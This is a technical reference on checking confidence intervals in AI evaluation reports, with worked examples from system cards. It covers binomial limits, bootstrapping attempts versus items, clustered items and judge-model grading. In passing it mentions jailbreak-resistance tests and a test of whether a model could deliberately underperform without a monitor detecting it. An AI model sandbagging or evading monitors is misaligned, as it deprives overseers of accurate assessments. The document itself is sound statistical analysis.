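In the middle column, extra attempts soon stop narrowing the error bar, because they can't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of items. The half-width there never falls below 5.7 points, however many attempts the model makes. The lower limit keeps falling as K increases, so the check becomes weaker. Anthropic reports a GPQA Diamond score for Claude Opus 4.6 of 91.31% from 198 questions with five attempts each, which permits half-widths from 1.8 to 3.9 points. The model's SWE-bench Verified score, 80.84% from 500 problems with 25 attempts each, permits half-widths from 0.7 to 3.4 points, and very few mistakes would produce a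 bar outside that range.

A bar narrower than the lower limit can't be a correct 95% interval for performance on new items if the stated n and K are right and the attempts are independent. The developer may have plotted one standard error, treated the items as fixed and counted only the random variation between attempts at the same item, or used more items or attempts than the report states.

The checker should allow a small margin below the lower limit, because the developer has to estimate the standard error from the results. If all the items are equally hard, the estimate will fall below the limit about half the time. With 100 items, four attempts at each and a score of 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 6%, so a half-width of 4.6 points instead of 4.9 would be within the usual error.

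A bar exactly at the lower limit is also worth checking, because a developer can get this width by treating each attempt as a separate item, so that 100 items with four attempts each count as 400. Miller warns against this because several answers to the same question aren't independent. The resulting bar would be correct only if every item were equally hard.

The upper limit is much firmer. For any set of results between 0 and 1 with average p, the variance can't exceed p(1 − p), so an estimate can't go above the limit by chance. (Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as many programs do, adds about 0.5% to the width for 100 items.) A wider bar can't have come from the ordinary 95% calculation on n unrelated items. The items may come in related groups, the developer may have used a higher confidence level or a smaller sample, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

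A table of jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, gives a 95% interval for each score but not the number of prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. For two of the newer models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all ten scores are consistent with a test of 400 prompts, a match that would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 times. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, resisted 59.0% of the prompts about cyberattacks, with an interval from 53.9% to 64.1%. The interval's half-width is 5.1 points, or at least 5.05 after allowing for rounding. With 400 unrelated prompts, it could be no more than 4.8.

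The error bar implies between 350 and 364 prompts. Perhaps OpenAI scored fewer prompts for the older model. If it used a bootstrap with only a few hundred redraws, the ends of the interval would vary slightly from run to run. Or it may have adjusted for similarities between prompts, since attacker models generated them.

### Partial credit and the Llama 3 intervals

The upper limit also explains why the pass-or-fail formula tends to make the bars in Meta's Llama 3 report too wide on tests that award partial credit, which was Miller's objection. A common partial-credit score is F1, which measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in a reference answer. A partly correct answer might get 0.6.

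The pass-or-fail formula assumes that an average of 0.5 comes from half the answers scoring 1 and half scoring 0, which is the most spread-out way to get that average. If the scores of 1,000 answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct 95% half-width would be 1.8 points, but the formula would give 3.1. If every answer scored exactly 0.5, the correct half-width would be zero, and the formula would still give 3.1.

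Miller doesn't publish corrected widths for Llama 3, and nobody could calculate them from the average scores alone, because the right calculation divides the standard deviation of the individual scores by √n. Miller notes that Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations, uses this calculation.

An outsider who has only the average can still notice the problem. For a test with partial credit, the pass-or-fail width is the upper limit, and a correct bar reaches it only if every answer gets either full marks or none. A width ratio of exactly 1 is therefore a warning sign on this test, although it would be reassuring on a pass-or-fail test. The mistake makes the bar too wide, which at least makes a developer less likely to claim a difference that isn't there.

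### Miller's own tables

Miller illustrates his advice with two invented models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", and states that their results are fictional. The table of scores includes the number of questions and the standard error, so readers can do the check from the table alone.

| Test | Questions | Model | Score | Printed SE | SE from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | Galleon | 65.5% | 0.7 | 0.67 |
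| MATH | 5,000 | Dreadnought | 63.0% | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| HumanEval | 164 | Galleon | 83.6% | 3.2 | 2.89 |
| HumanEval | 164 | Dreadnought | 86.7% | 3.0 | 2.65 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | Galleon | 75.3% | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | Dreadnought | 78.0% | 0.9 | 0.83 |

The standard errors for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, agree with the formula. Both standard errors for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are too large even after allowing for rounding. Dreadnought's standard error for MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, is also slightly too large, since a value printed as 0.9 must be at least 0.85.

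Repeated attempts can't explain the three mismatches, because they only make a standard error smaller. About 131 questions would account for both HumanEval figures, but HumanEval has 164. None of these numbers come from real data, so the mismatches may just be the result of a careless example.

A different table in the paper gives Dreadnought's HumanEval score as 87.7% instead of 86.7%. The 87.7% figure is wrong, because Miller gives the difference between the models as 3.1 points, which matches 86.7%.

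None of this affects his statistical argument, but it shows that someone who knows the formula well enough to write a guide to it can print numbers that fail the check without having any reason to mislead.

### Checking a claim that two models differ

Developers often make claims about a difference without printing an error bar for it. They may write that a new model is significantly better than an old one, or that a drop in its score is not significant. These claims are harder to check than a single error bar, because the two models are usually tested on the same items and tend to get the same ones wrong.

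If A and B are two models, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between their results on individual items. It is 1 if the results rise and fall together perfectly, and zero if one model's result on an item gives no information about the other's. Setting r to zero gives the simpler formula for unrelated samples. Miller recommends that developers report r, but few readers will ever have it. In Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, the typical range for leading models on popular tests is 0.3 to 0.7.

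Two models on the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard score 46.44% and 44.32%, a gap of 2.1 points. For the gap to be significant at the 5% level, it must be larger than the 95% half-width of the difference, which depends on r as follows:

| Correlation between the models' results | 95% half-width of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 points |
| 0.3 | 2.3 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points |
| 0.7 | 1.5 points |

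The gap is significant if the correlation is above about 0.41, which is well within the range that Anthropic reports. Scale Labs wouldn't consider either model better, because it requires that their 95% intervals don't overlap. At these scores that takes a gap of 3.9 points. The rule is simple and cautious, but two models with overlapping intervals may still differ significantly.

If the checker doesn't want to assume anything about the correlation, there are wider limits that follow from the scores alone. For pass-or-fail items with one attempt each, the standard error of the difference is

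√((D − d²)/n)

where d is the difference in scores and D is the share of items that one model passes and the other fails. D must be at least as large as d. It can't be larger than the two pass rates added together, or the two failure rates added together, whichever is smaller. For the two models on the leaderboard, this allows half-widths from 0.6 to 3.7 points, so the scores alone can't settle whether the gap is significant.

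Miller's table of differences between his fictional models gives the correlation r, so the formula applies directly. For HumanEval, the printed standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 and a correlation of 0.64 give a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference, but Miller prints 2.1. Correcting it would widen the 95% interval from (−7.2, +1.0) to (−8.3, +2.1), which doesn't change his conclusion that the difference could be chance.

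Another slip affects Miller's advice on how many questions a new test should have. For two models whose scores each have a variance of 1/12 and are correlated at 0.5, he gives the variance of the difference as 1/9. By his own formula it should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24, which is 1/12. From 1/9, he calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and he recommends at least 1,000 for new tests. With 1/12, a test needs about 727 questions. He chose the inputs only as a reasonable example, so 1,000 is still a sensible rule of thumb.

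### "Not statistically significant"

OpenAI makes a claim of this kind in the GPT-6 Astra card. One test measures how often the model responds safely to combined text and image requests that it should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". The passage doesn't give the number of prompts, the statistical test or the significance level.

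To test the claim, an outsider would need all three, along with the two scores and the number of attempts per prompt. The most useful additional counts would be the prompts that only Astra handled safely and those that only GPT-5.6 Sol did. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired pass-or-fail results, leaves out the prompts on which the models agree and calculates how likely fair coin flips would be to split the rest at least as unevenly.

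If two models disagree on five prompts and the same model does worse on all five, the p-value is .063, and with six prompts it is .031. So a net loss of five prompts or fewer can't be significant at the 5% level, whatever the correlation.

OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a rough idea of what this means for Astra. It reports a score of 0.999 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the hate prompts in the same image test. With one attempt per prompt, a score that rounds to 0.999 requires at least 667 prompts. Suppose there were exactly 667 and Sol failed one. If Astra scored 0.991 or higher, its net loss would be at most five prompts, and the drop would not be significant under McNemar's test, as OpenAI claims. At 0.988 or lower, the drop would be significant even under an unpaired test. Between those scores, significance would depend on whether Astra also failed the prompt that Sol failed.

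But two failures in 2,000 prompts would also give a score of 0.999. Astra could then fail a net six more prompts and its score would drop by only 0.3 percentage points. The two scores aren't enough to calculate the error bars without the number of prompts.

OpenAI does describe its method elsewhere in the GPT-5.6 card. To forecast how the model would behave after release, it reran past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and compared the rates of rule-breaking responses. It used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two proportions as if they came from separate samples, with a significance level of 0.1 and no correction for multiple comparisons. The only significant changes were a rise in rule-breaking sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and a fall in poor responses about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. A reader who had the number of conversations could repeat this test.

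For the image tests in the same card, OpenAI states that "minor regressions are not statistically significant" and gives seven models' scores to three decimals, but does not give the number of prompts. On prompts about extremism, GPT-5.5 scored 0.986, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.975 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, 0.966. If every model made one attempt at the same prompts, the smallest set that could produce all seven scores has 552 prompts.

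With 552 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed 8 and Sol failed 14. The six extra failures would be significant at the 5% level only if Sol failed every prompt that GPT-5.5 failed, so OpenAI's claim is quite plausible for Sol. With more than about 1,500 prompts at the same failure rates, it would not be, because the drop would be significant even without allowing for the pairing.

Luna's result is harder to reconcile with the claim. Luna failed 19 prompts, 11 more than the model it was compared with. McNemar's test gives a p-value between .001 and .052, depending on how many failures the two models shared. The p-value is above .05 only if they shared none, and it is always below the 0.1 level that OpenAI used for its forecasts. A larger set of prompts would make the drop more significant.

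OpenAI may not have counted Luna's drop as minor, or may have compared it with a different model. It may also have used a stricter threshold because it was making many comparisons. Another possible explanation is that the 552 attempts might be four attempts at each of 138 prompts, which could make the standard error of each score up to twice as large.

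## Narrow bars from resampling attempts on fixed items

An error bar can fall below the permitted range without any mistake in the arithmetic. A developer who runs each item several times can bootstrap in a way that redraws only the attempts and leaves the set of items alone. The resulting bar describes how much the score would vary if the same model took the same test again. It leaves out the luck of which items the test happened to contain, which can be the larger source of uncertainty. OpenAI described this method in two system cards in 2025 and warned that it can make intervals too narrow. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

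### Redrawing attempts and redrawing items

Suppose a model attempts each of 100 items four times. It fails 20 items on every attempt, passes 20 once, 20 twice, 20 three times and 20 all four times, so it scores 50%. We would expect these results on average if the items' true pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

In attempt resampling, a program draws four results at random from each item's own four recorded results, putting each one back before the next draw. An item with three passes and one failure might come out with four passes, or with two. The program then averages the 400 drawn results to get one simulated score, which always includes all 100 items. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated scores form the error bar.

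In item resampling, the program instead picks a whole item at random 100 times, again with replacement, and keeps each item's four results unchanged. Some items appear two or three times in a simulated test, and on average about 37 of the 100 don't appear at all. If a simulated test includes more of the easy items, its score goes up.

With these results, resampling attempts gives a 95% half-width of 3.5 points, and resampling items gives 6.9. A developer could truthfully label either interval a "95% bootstrap confidence interval".

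When resampling items, there is no need to redraw the attempts as well, because luck in the attempts already affects how much the items' averages differ. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed tested this on simulated data with a known true accuracy. With 200 items and five attempts at each, resampling only the items gave intervals that contained the true accuracy in 95.2% of 2,000 trials. Redrawing the attempts within each item as well roughly double-counted the luck in them, so the intervals were about 30% wider and contained the true accuracy in 98.9% of trials.

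### The variance that attempt resampling keeps

By the previous section's split, the variance of a score averaged over n items is

(Var(x) + A/K)/n

where x is an item's true pass rate. Var(x) comes from the choice of items, and A, the average of x(1 − x), comes from luck in the attempts. Attempt resampling holds the items fixed, so Var(x) drops out and the variance it tries to estimate is only

A/(nK)

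When pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and A is 1/6. The table gives the 95% half-widths for the 100-item example under different calculations.

| Calculation | 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| One attempt per item, items treated as a sample | 9.8 points |
| Four attempts per item, items treated as a sample | 6.9 points |
| All 400 attempts treated as separate items | 4.9 points |
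| Four attempts per item, items fixed, true value | 4.0 points |
| Four attempts per item, items fixed, attempt resampling | 3.5 points |

A checker who treated the 3.5-point bar as an ordinary 95% interval would calculate an implied sample size of 800, twice the number of attempts and eight times the number of items. As an interval for generalized accuracy (how well the model does on items of this kind), the bar is half as wide as it should be. It would contain the true value about 67% of the time instead of 95%.

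Resampling attempts on fixed items never gives a wider bar than treating every attempt as a separate item, and the two bars are equal only if every item has the same observed pass rate. The bar from treating every attempt as a separate item is also the lower limit of the permitted range. A bar clearly above that limit must therefore come from another procedure, or from fewer items or attempts than the developer reported.

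The two kinds of bar still differ when each item gets more attempts. With 25 attempts per item in the same example, resampling attempts would give a half-width of 1.6 points, while the bar for generalized accuracy would need a half-width of 5.9 points.

### Items that always give the same result

The last two rows of the table differ, even though both treat the items as fixed, because the bootstrap can only resample observed results.

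If the model passed all four attempts at an item, or failed all four, every redraw gives the same result, and the item adds nothing to the width of the bar. In the example, 40 of the 100 items are like this. Some of them are certain passes or failures, but an item with a true pass rate of 90% also has a 66% chance of four passes in a row, and the bootstrap then treats its pass rate as 100%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains an example of this. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had failed all 16 attempts at a simulated hacking exercise in an earlier evaluation, but it succeeded once when OpenAI ran the exercise 30 times. Resampling the original 16 attempts would have given an error bar of zero, because every resample would contain only failures. But a model that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average has a 58% chance of failing 16 in a row.

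With K attempts per item, the bootstrap captures on average only (K − 1)/K of the true variance between attempts. With four attempts, it captures three quarters, so the error bar is 13% too narrow even for performance on these exact items. With one attempt, it captures none, because resampling a single result always returns that result.

| Attempts per item | Attempt resampling | True value, items fixed | Items treated as a sample |
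|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.9 |

The table again gives 95% half-widths in points for 100 items with evenly spread difficulty. The attempt-resampling bar widens from one attempt to two, even though the score becomes more precise. Multiplying the half-width by √(K/(K − 1)) removes this bias on average. A developer can do this, and so can an outsider who knows K and is sure of the method. For four attempts the factor is 1.15, which corrects a half-width of 3.5 points to 4.0.

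### How much variation comes from the attempts

The even spread of difficulty in the example is only an assumption. Under it, two thirds of the variance of a single attempt comes from luck in the attempt and one third from differences between items. For a more consistent model, luck would account for a smaller share, so resampling attempts would leave out more of the variance.

We can measure that share by running the same test repeatedly. The GPT-5 card includes results from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, which ran each model ten times on each of its tests. SecureBio reports the mean score and the standard deviation across the ten runs. On its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, the results were:

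| Model | Mean ± standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 41.4 ± 1.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, version trained not to refuse | 37.7 ± 1.9% |
| o3 | 42.0 ± 0.9% |

The questions were the same in every run, so only differences between attempts could make these scores vary. The card doesn't give the number of questions in SecureBio's runs, but OpenAI lists 322 questions for the virology set in its GPT-6 Astra card and 350 in earlier cards. If a single run's results were all luck, its score would have a standard deviation of 2.6 to 2.7 points. The observed standard deviation, pooled across the three models, is about 1.6 points, so the attempts account for roughly a third of the variance expected from luck alone. With only thirty runs, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds.

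The ± figures in the table show how much a single run's score varies, and are not 95% intervals. The mean of ten runs is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.5 points for GPT-5 Thinking on these questions. If the questions are a sample and a third of the variance comes from the attempts, the 95% half-width for the same mean is about 4.5 points.

Indeed uses the opposite share, the part of the variance that comes from differences between items, called the intraclass correlation. In its runs of five small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.9. With five attempts per item, a nominal 95% bar from resampling attempts contains the model's generalized accuracy about 92% of the time if the items don't differ at all, but only about 20% of the time if 90% of the variance comes from differences between items.

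### OpenAI's description of its method

In its system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) calculates 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 with a bootstrap that "resamples model attempts per problem". OpenAI warns that this method captures the randomness in repeated attempts at the same problems but not all the variation between problems, so it can produce "overly tight confidence intervals", especially when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts.

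This disclosure is much better than a bare error bar because it gives the confidence level, what the procedure redraws, and the direction in which it is likely to be wrong. Anthropic's label "bootstrap sampling within problems" seems to describe the same procedure, but without the warning.

OpenAI's warning that the method "can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets" is still partly misleading, because the bars are too narrow by the same proportion on large tests. As the number of items grows, the variation from items and the variation from attempts shrink at the same rate. In the evenly spread example with four attempts, the bar is half the width needed for generalized accuracy whether the test has 100 items or 10,000. The missing uncertainty does matter less on a larger test, because it is smaller in absolute terms.

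OpenAI also calls the procedure "standard" and "widely used", but other guidance points to resampling the items. All five bootstraps that Indeed tested do this, and Miller's formulas also treat the items as a sample.

The stated method can't have worked for every result in the card. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming tasks, OpenAI made one attempt per problem and cautioned that there may be "significant variance between runs". Resampling a single attempt per problem gives an error bar of zero length. OpenAI must therefore have calculated any visible bar on the SWE-Lancer chart another way, and a missing bar wouldn't indicate how precise the score is.

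### Predicting the bars on OpenAI's charts

The o3 card's text doesn't give the interval widths, so a checker has to measure them on the charts and compare them with predictions.

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gives all the information needed to predict the error bar. It used 477 of the benchmark's 500 programming problems, averaged four attempts at each, and reports 71% for a version of o3 trained not to refuse requests. For two biology tests, it gives the number of questions (350 on virology and 108 on errors in laboratory protocols) but not the number of attempts.

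The scores in the GPT-6 Astra card help estimate the missing number of attempts per question. Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions, or 63.11% if refusals count as successes. Five is the smallest number of attempts per question that fits each of these scores, and three is the smallest that fits its 41.36% on the 108 protocol questions. OpenAI may have used different numbers in April 2025, but five and three are reasonable guesses.

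The table uses those guesses and assumes scores of 50% for virology and 40% for protocols. It also assumes that a third of the variance comes from the attempts, as in SecureBio's reruns. The last column needs no assumption about how much the items differ in difficulty.

| Test | Items × attempts | Item resampling | Attempt resampling | Widest possible with attempt resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
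| Virology | 350 × 5 | ±4.5 | ±1.2 | ±2.3 |
| Protocols | 108 × 3 | ±8.1 | ±2.5 | ±5.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 477 × 4 | ±3.5 | ±1.0 | ±2.0 |

These differences are large enough to measure on most charts. A SWE-bench bar of about one point on either side would fit OpenAI's description, while one of 3.5 points would contradict it. The biology predictions are weaker because the number of attempts is a guess. If OpenAI made only three attempts at each virology question, the widest possible bar would be 3.0 points instead of 2.3.

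A good match would show that the measured bar is consistent with the stated one, but it wouldn't prove which method OpenAI used. It would also show that readers shouldn't treat the bar as an estimate of how the model would do on other questions.

### What happened to the explanation

OpenAI repeated the explanation almost word for word in the GPT-5 card of August 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still opened its capabilities assessment with the warning that the scores are lower bounds on what the model can do, but the paragraph about bootstrapping no longer followed. That paragraph is also missing from the same part of the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026.

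OpenAI may have changed its method, or kept it and stopped describing it. Anyone measuring a bar in one of the newer capability charts can't assume that the 2025 explanation still applies.

The choice of method can matter a great deal on a small test. The GPT-5.4 card includes 20 research and engineering problems that had each taken a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. The best model scored 8.33%, which isn't possible with one or two attempts per problem but fits five successes in 60 attempts, or three attempts per problem.

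The model could have got those five successes by solving one problem three times and another twice. Attempt resampling would then give a half-width of about 2.7 points, and item resampling about 11.2. If it had instead solved five different problems once each, the half-widths would be about 6.0 from attempt resampling and 6.3 from item resampling. These figures are rough because a bell curve describes such a small sample badly. At the same score, a more consistent model gets a narrower bar from attempt resampling and a wider one from item resampling.

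The Astra card names its error-bar method for some charts. OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform without a monitor detecting it, using 400 multiple-choice questions with three samples each, and captioned the error bars as 95% Wilson intervals. A Wilson interval expresses the uncertainty of a proportion, using the number of successes and the number of trials.

The caption names the formula for the error bar but doesn't specify whether OpenAI counted repeated attempts as separate trials, for a total of 1,200 rather than 400. For an accuracy of 84.8%, one of the figures OpenAI reports from this test, 400 trials would give a half-width of 3.5 points and 1,200 would give 2.0. The 2.0-point half-width would be right for generalized accuracy only if all the questions were equally hard for the model.

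### When the fixed-item bar is the right one

There is a serious case for treating items as fixed, because developers seldom choose test questions at random from a defined population. They collect whatever good questions they can find or write. An interval for performance on "questions of this kind" therefore depends on an imaginary population. One analysis openly treats MMLU-Pro questions as a sample from a "hypothetical super-population" of similar questions. An interval for performance on these exact questions needs no such assumption, and it can be tested directly by running the model again.

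That is the right question for an engineer who wants to know whether a software change affected a model's score on a fixed set of tests, and for an outsider trying to reproduce a published result. If the outsider runs the same questions under the same conditions and gets a very different score, the choice of questions can't explain the difference.

Even then, the printed bar is too narrow for a direct comparison, because the rerun's score also varies by chance. In the 100-item example, the correct fixed-item half-width is 4.0 points, but two runs of four attempts each could easily differ by up to 5.7 points. A rerun's score would fall inside the 3.5-point bootstrap bar only about 77% of the time. A rerun score outside the original error bar is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

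Fixed-item bars also make it easier to compare two models on the same test. When the items are fixed, one model's attempts are independent of the other's, so a reader can use the formula for independent samples without knowing the correlation between the models' results.

In the GPT-5 card, for example, OpenAI calls GPT-5 Thinking the strongest model on TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about failed laboratory procedures, where it leads o3 by one percentage point. Suppose both models scored about 40% with ten attempts per question, and a third of the variance in their scores came from differences between attempts at the same question. The 95% half-width of the difference would be 2.0 points for a rerun on the same questions, so a rerun could quite easily reverse the order. That half-width doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the lead would carry over to other laboratory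 procedures.

Many results in system cards, though, are meant to measure something broader than performance on the test questions. OpenAI uses the 108 protocol questions to judge whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work, as part of deciding what safeguards it needs. An error bar that leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions is too narrow for that decision, even if it accurately predicts the result of a rerun.

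This could matter for Astra's protocol score, which was 45.37% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its 54% threshold, which comes from tests of human experts. Assuming three attempts per question, resampling attempts could give a half-width of at most 5.4 points, which would put the whole interval below the threshold. If the questions are a sample, the correct half-width is between 5.4 and 9.4 points, depending on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The threshold is 8.6 points above the score, so the interval might reach it. The result didn't decide the outcome, because Astra exceeded the thresholds on three other biology tests and OpenAI applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

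## Wide bars from related items and other added variation

The upper limit from the binomial formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), holds only if the items are unrelated. Many tests contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or one question in ten languages, and the correct error bar for such a test can be several times wider than the limit. Grading by another model and the computer setup also add uncertainty, though printed bars rarely include it. For METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete, the number of items doesn't determine the width at all. (Figures in this section without a named source are calculations made for this reference.)

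### Why related items carry less information

Suppose a reading test has 20 passages with five questions each, and a model passes 60 of the 100 questions. If the questions were unrelated, the standard error would be 4.9 points. But suppose the model understands 12 passages and gets every question on them right, and misunderstands the other 8 and gets every question on them wrong. After the first question on each passage, the other four add no information. The test effectively has only 20 items, and the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or 11.0 points.

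Statisticians call such a group a cluster. They measure how strongly results within a cluster go together with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 1 in this example and 0 if the questions on a passage are no more alike than any others. If every cluster has m items, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated items that would be equally informative. With five questions per passage and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 100 questions are about as informative as 45 unrelated ones, and the 95% half-width grows from 9.6 to 14.2 points.

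The same formula applies to repeated attempts, because K attempts at one item are a cluster of K results. Setting ρ to 0 and 1 gives the two ends of the permitted range from the binomial section. Similarly, the bar for a test with C equal clusters can be at most √(p(1 − p)/C), so a checker who knows C can still recognise a bar that is too wide.

The correlation can also be negative. For example, a test might ask every question in two versions, one where the right answer is yes and one where it is no. A model that always answers yes would score exactly 50% whichever questions the test contained, so the correct error bar would have zero width.

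### The clustered standard error

An analyst who has the result for every item doesn't need to assume equal clusters or guess ρ. The formula that Miller recommends is

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same cluster. If both items in a pair scored above average, or both below, their product is positive and adds to the variance. If one scored above and the other below, the product is negative. The sum leaves out pairs from different clusters because the formula assumes that clusters are independent of each other.

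In the passage example, each correct answer is 0.4 above the average and each wrong one is 0.6 below it. Each passage has 20 ordered pairs, so the sum is 12 × 20 × 0.16 + 8 × 20 × 0.36, or 96. Dividing by 100² gives 0.0096, and adding the ordinary variance of 0.0024 gives 0.012. The square root is 11.0 points, the same answer as before.

### Measured effects on three tests

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error from Anthropic models' results on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns are derived from his figures.

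| Test | Questions | Clusters | Plain SE | Clustered SE | Implied ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.10 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.28 | about 700 |

For DROP, the clustered standard error is about 3.05 times the plain one, so the design effect is 9.3. The average passage has 16.4 questions, so ρ is 8.3/15.4, or 0.54.

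The implied correlations are based on the assumption that all clusters in a test are the same size, which is true of MGSM but probably not of the reading tests. If the standard deviation of the number of questions per DROP passage were half the mean, ρ would be about 0.43. The effective sample sizes don't depend on this assumption, because calculating them requires only the ratio of the two standard errors.

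The reading tests DROP and RACE-H differ so much that no standard correction would work for both. An outsider who applied DROP's factor of three to RACE-H would get an error bar almost three times too wide.

Clustering can also change whether one model's lead over another is significant. In Miller's fictional MGSM results, Dreadnought leads Galleon by 2.7 points. With the plain standard errors and his correlation of 0.37 between the models, the 95% interval for the lead would be 0.7 to 4.7 points, so the lead would be significant. Miller's interval, which uses the clustered standard errors, is −0.7 to 6.1 points. It includes zero, so the lead could be due to chance.

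### When an exact match is the mistake

Miller thinks the reading-comprehension bars in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow because they match the binomial formula, which ignores clustering. For a score of 80% on DROP, the formula gives a 95% half-width of 0.8 points, but the correct half-width would be 2.4 points if the results were as strongly clustered as those of Anthropic's models.

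Meta also used a pass-or-fail formula for DROP, which usually awards partial credit. This mistake widens the bar, but probably not enough to cancel the first mistake, which narrows it. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula's bar would be 1.7 times too wide for unrelated questions. With clustering as strong as in Miller's data, the bar would still be about 1.8 times too narrow.

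Before calculating anything, a checker should find out whether the items come in groups. If they do, a width ratio of exactly 1 suggests that the developer ignored the grouping. A ratio of 1.9 on MGSM would suggest that the developer accounted for it.

### Clusters that reports don't mention

The grouping is obvious when questions share a passage, but not always. The jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card may be an example of a less obvious grouping. Their scores are consistent with a set of 400 prompts. According to OpenAI, attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts. Half came from a single "held-out" attacker, one that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data.

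If there are 400 prompts, one attacker wrote 200 of them. Perhaps it found a few tricks and reused them, so that a model vulnerable to one prompt would be vulnerable to many. In a cluster this large, a correlation of only ρ = 0.01 makes the correct error bar 1.7 times as wide as the simple one, and ρ = 0.05 makes it 3.3 times as wide.

OpenAI's printed intervals don't seem to include an adjustment of this kind. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol on cyberattack prompts is only about 6% wider than the one 400 unrelated prompts would produce. An adjustment for clusters of 200 would give that width only if ρ were about 0.0006. An adjustment for pairs of similar prompts with a correlation of 0.12 would fit equally well, as would a slightly smaller set of prompts.

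The simple bar is fine for measuring resistance to more prompts from the same attackers in the same proportions. But OpenAI used the held-out attacker to test how well the model's robustness generalizes, and for attackers in general the relevant sample size is the number of attackers, which OpenAI doesn't give. If there were only two or three, no formula would produce a trustworthy bar, and a separate score for each attacker would be more useful.

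SWE-bench Verified may have the same problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that the benchmark's tasks come from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and django. A model that knows one project's code well has an advantage on every task from that project. If the 500 tasks came equally from a dozen projects and ρ were 0.05, the 95% half-width for a score of 80% would be 6.1 points instead of 3.5.

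### Grading by another model

Developers often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade answers that a simple program can't. Because a judge may grade the same answer differently each time, some developers ask it several times and combine the ratings. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much the extra ratings help. They had seven judges rate each of 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 ratings.

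The judges mostly gave similar ratings when they rated the same answer again. On the 150 answers that were about half right and half wrong, correlations between ratings of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design-effect formula, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At the median correlation across both sets of answers, a standard error that treats the ten ratings as independent is about 2.7 times too small.

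As with repeated attempts, a developer can average the ratings for each answer and calculate the standard error from those averages, which already include the judge's random variation.

The judge's consistent mistakes are a separate problem. For the most accurate judge on those 150 answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted and the share of right answers it rejected added up to 9.4%. If the two shares were equal, a model with a true score of 80% would be scored at about 77%. More ratings wouldn't remove this error, and an error bar calculated from the number of items doesn't include it.

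A developer can estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of human-graded answers and correct the score. The correction should widen the error bar. If the true score were 50% and the judge's two error rates were equal, the bar would be 10% wider with the most accurate judge and 78% wider with a small judge whose error rates added up to 43.9%. Uncertainty about the error rates would widen it further. A check based on the binomial formula would then flag the bar, even though the developer was right to correct the score.

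Estimating those error rates without human grades is risky. When Zhang and Martinez used a standard model that treats repeated ratings as independent, none of its 42 nominal 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong answers contained the rate calculated from human labels. Allowing for correlation between the ratings raised coverage to 90% on the balanced set of answers.

### Hardware and software settings

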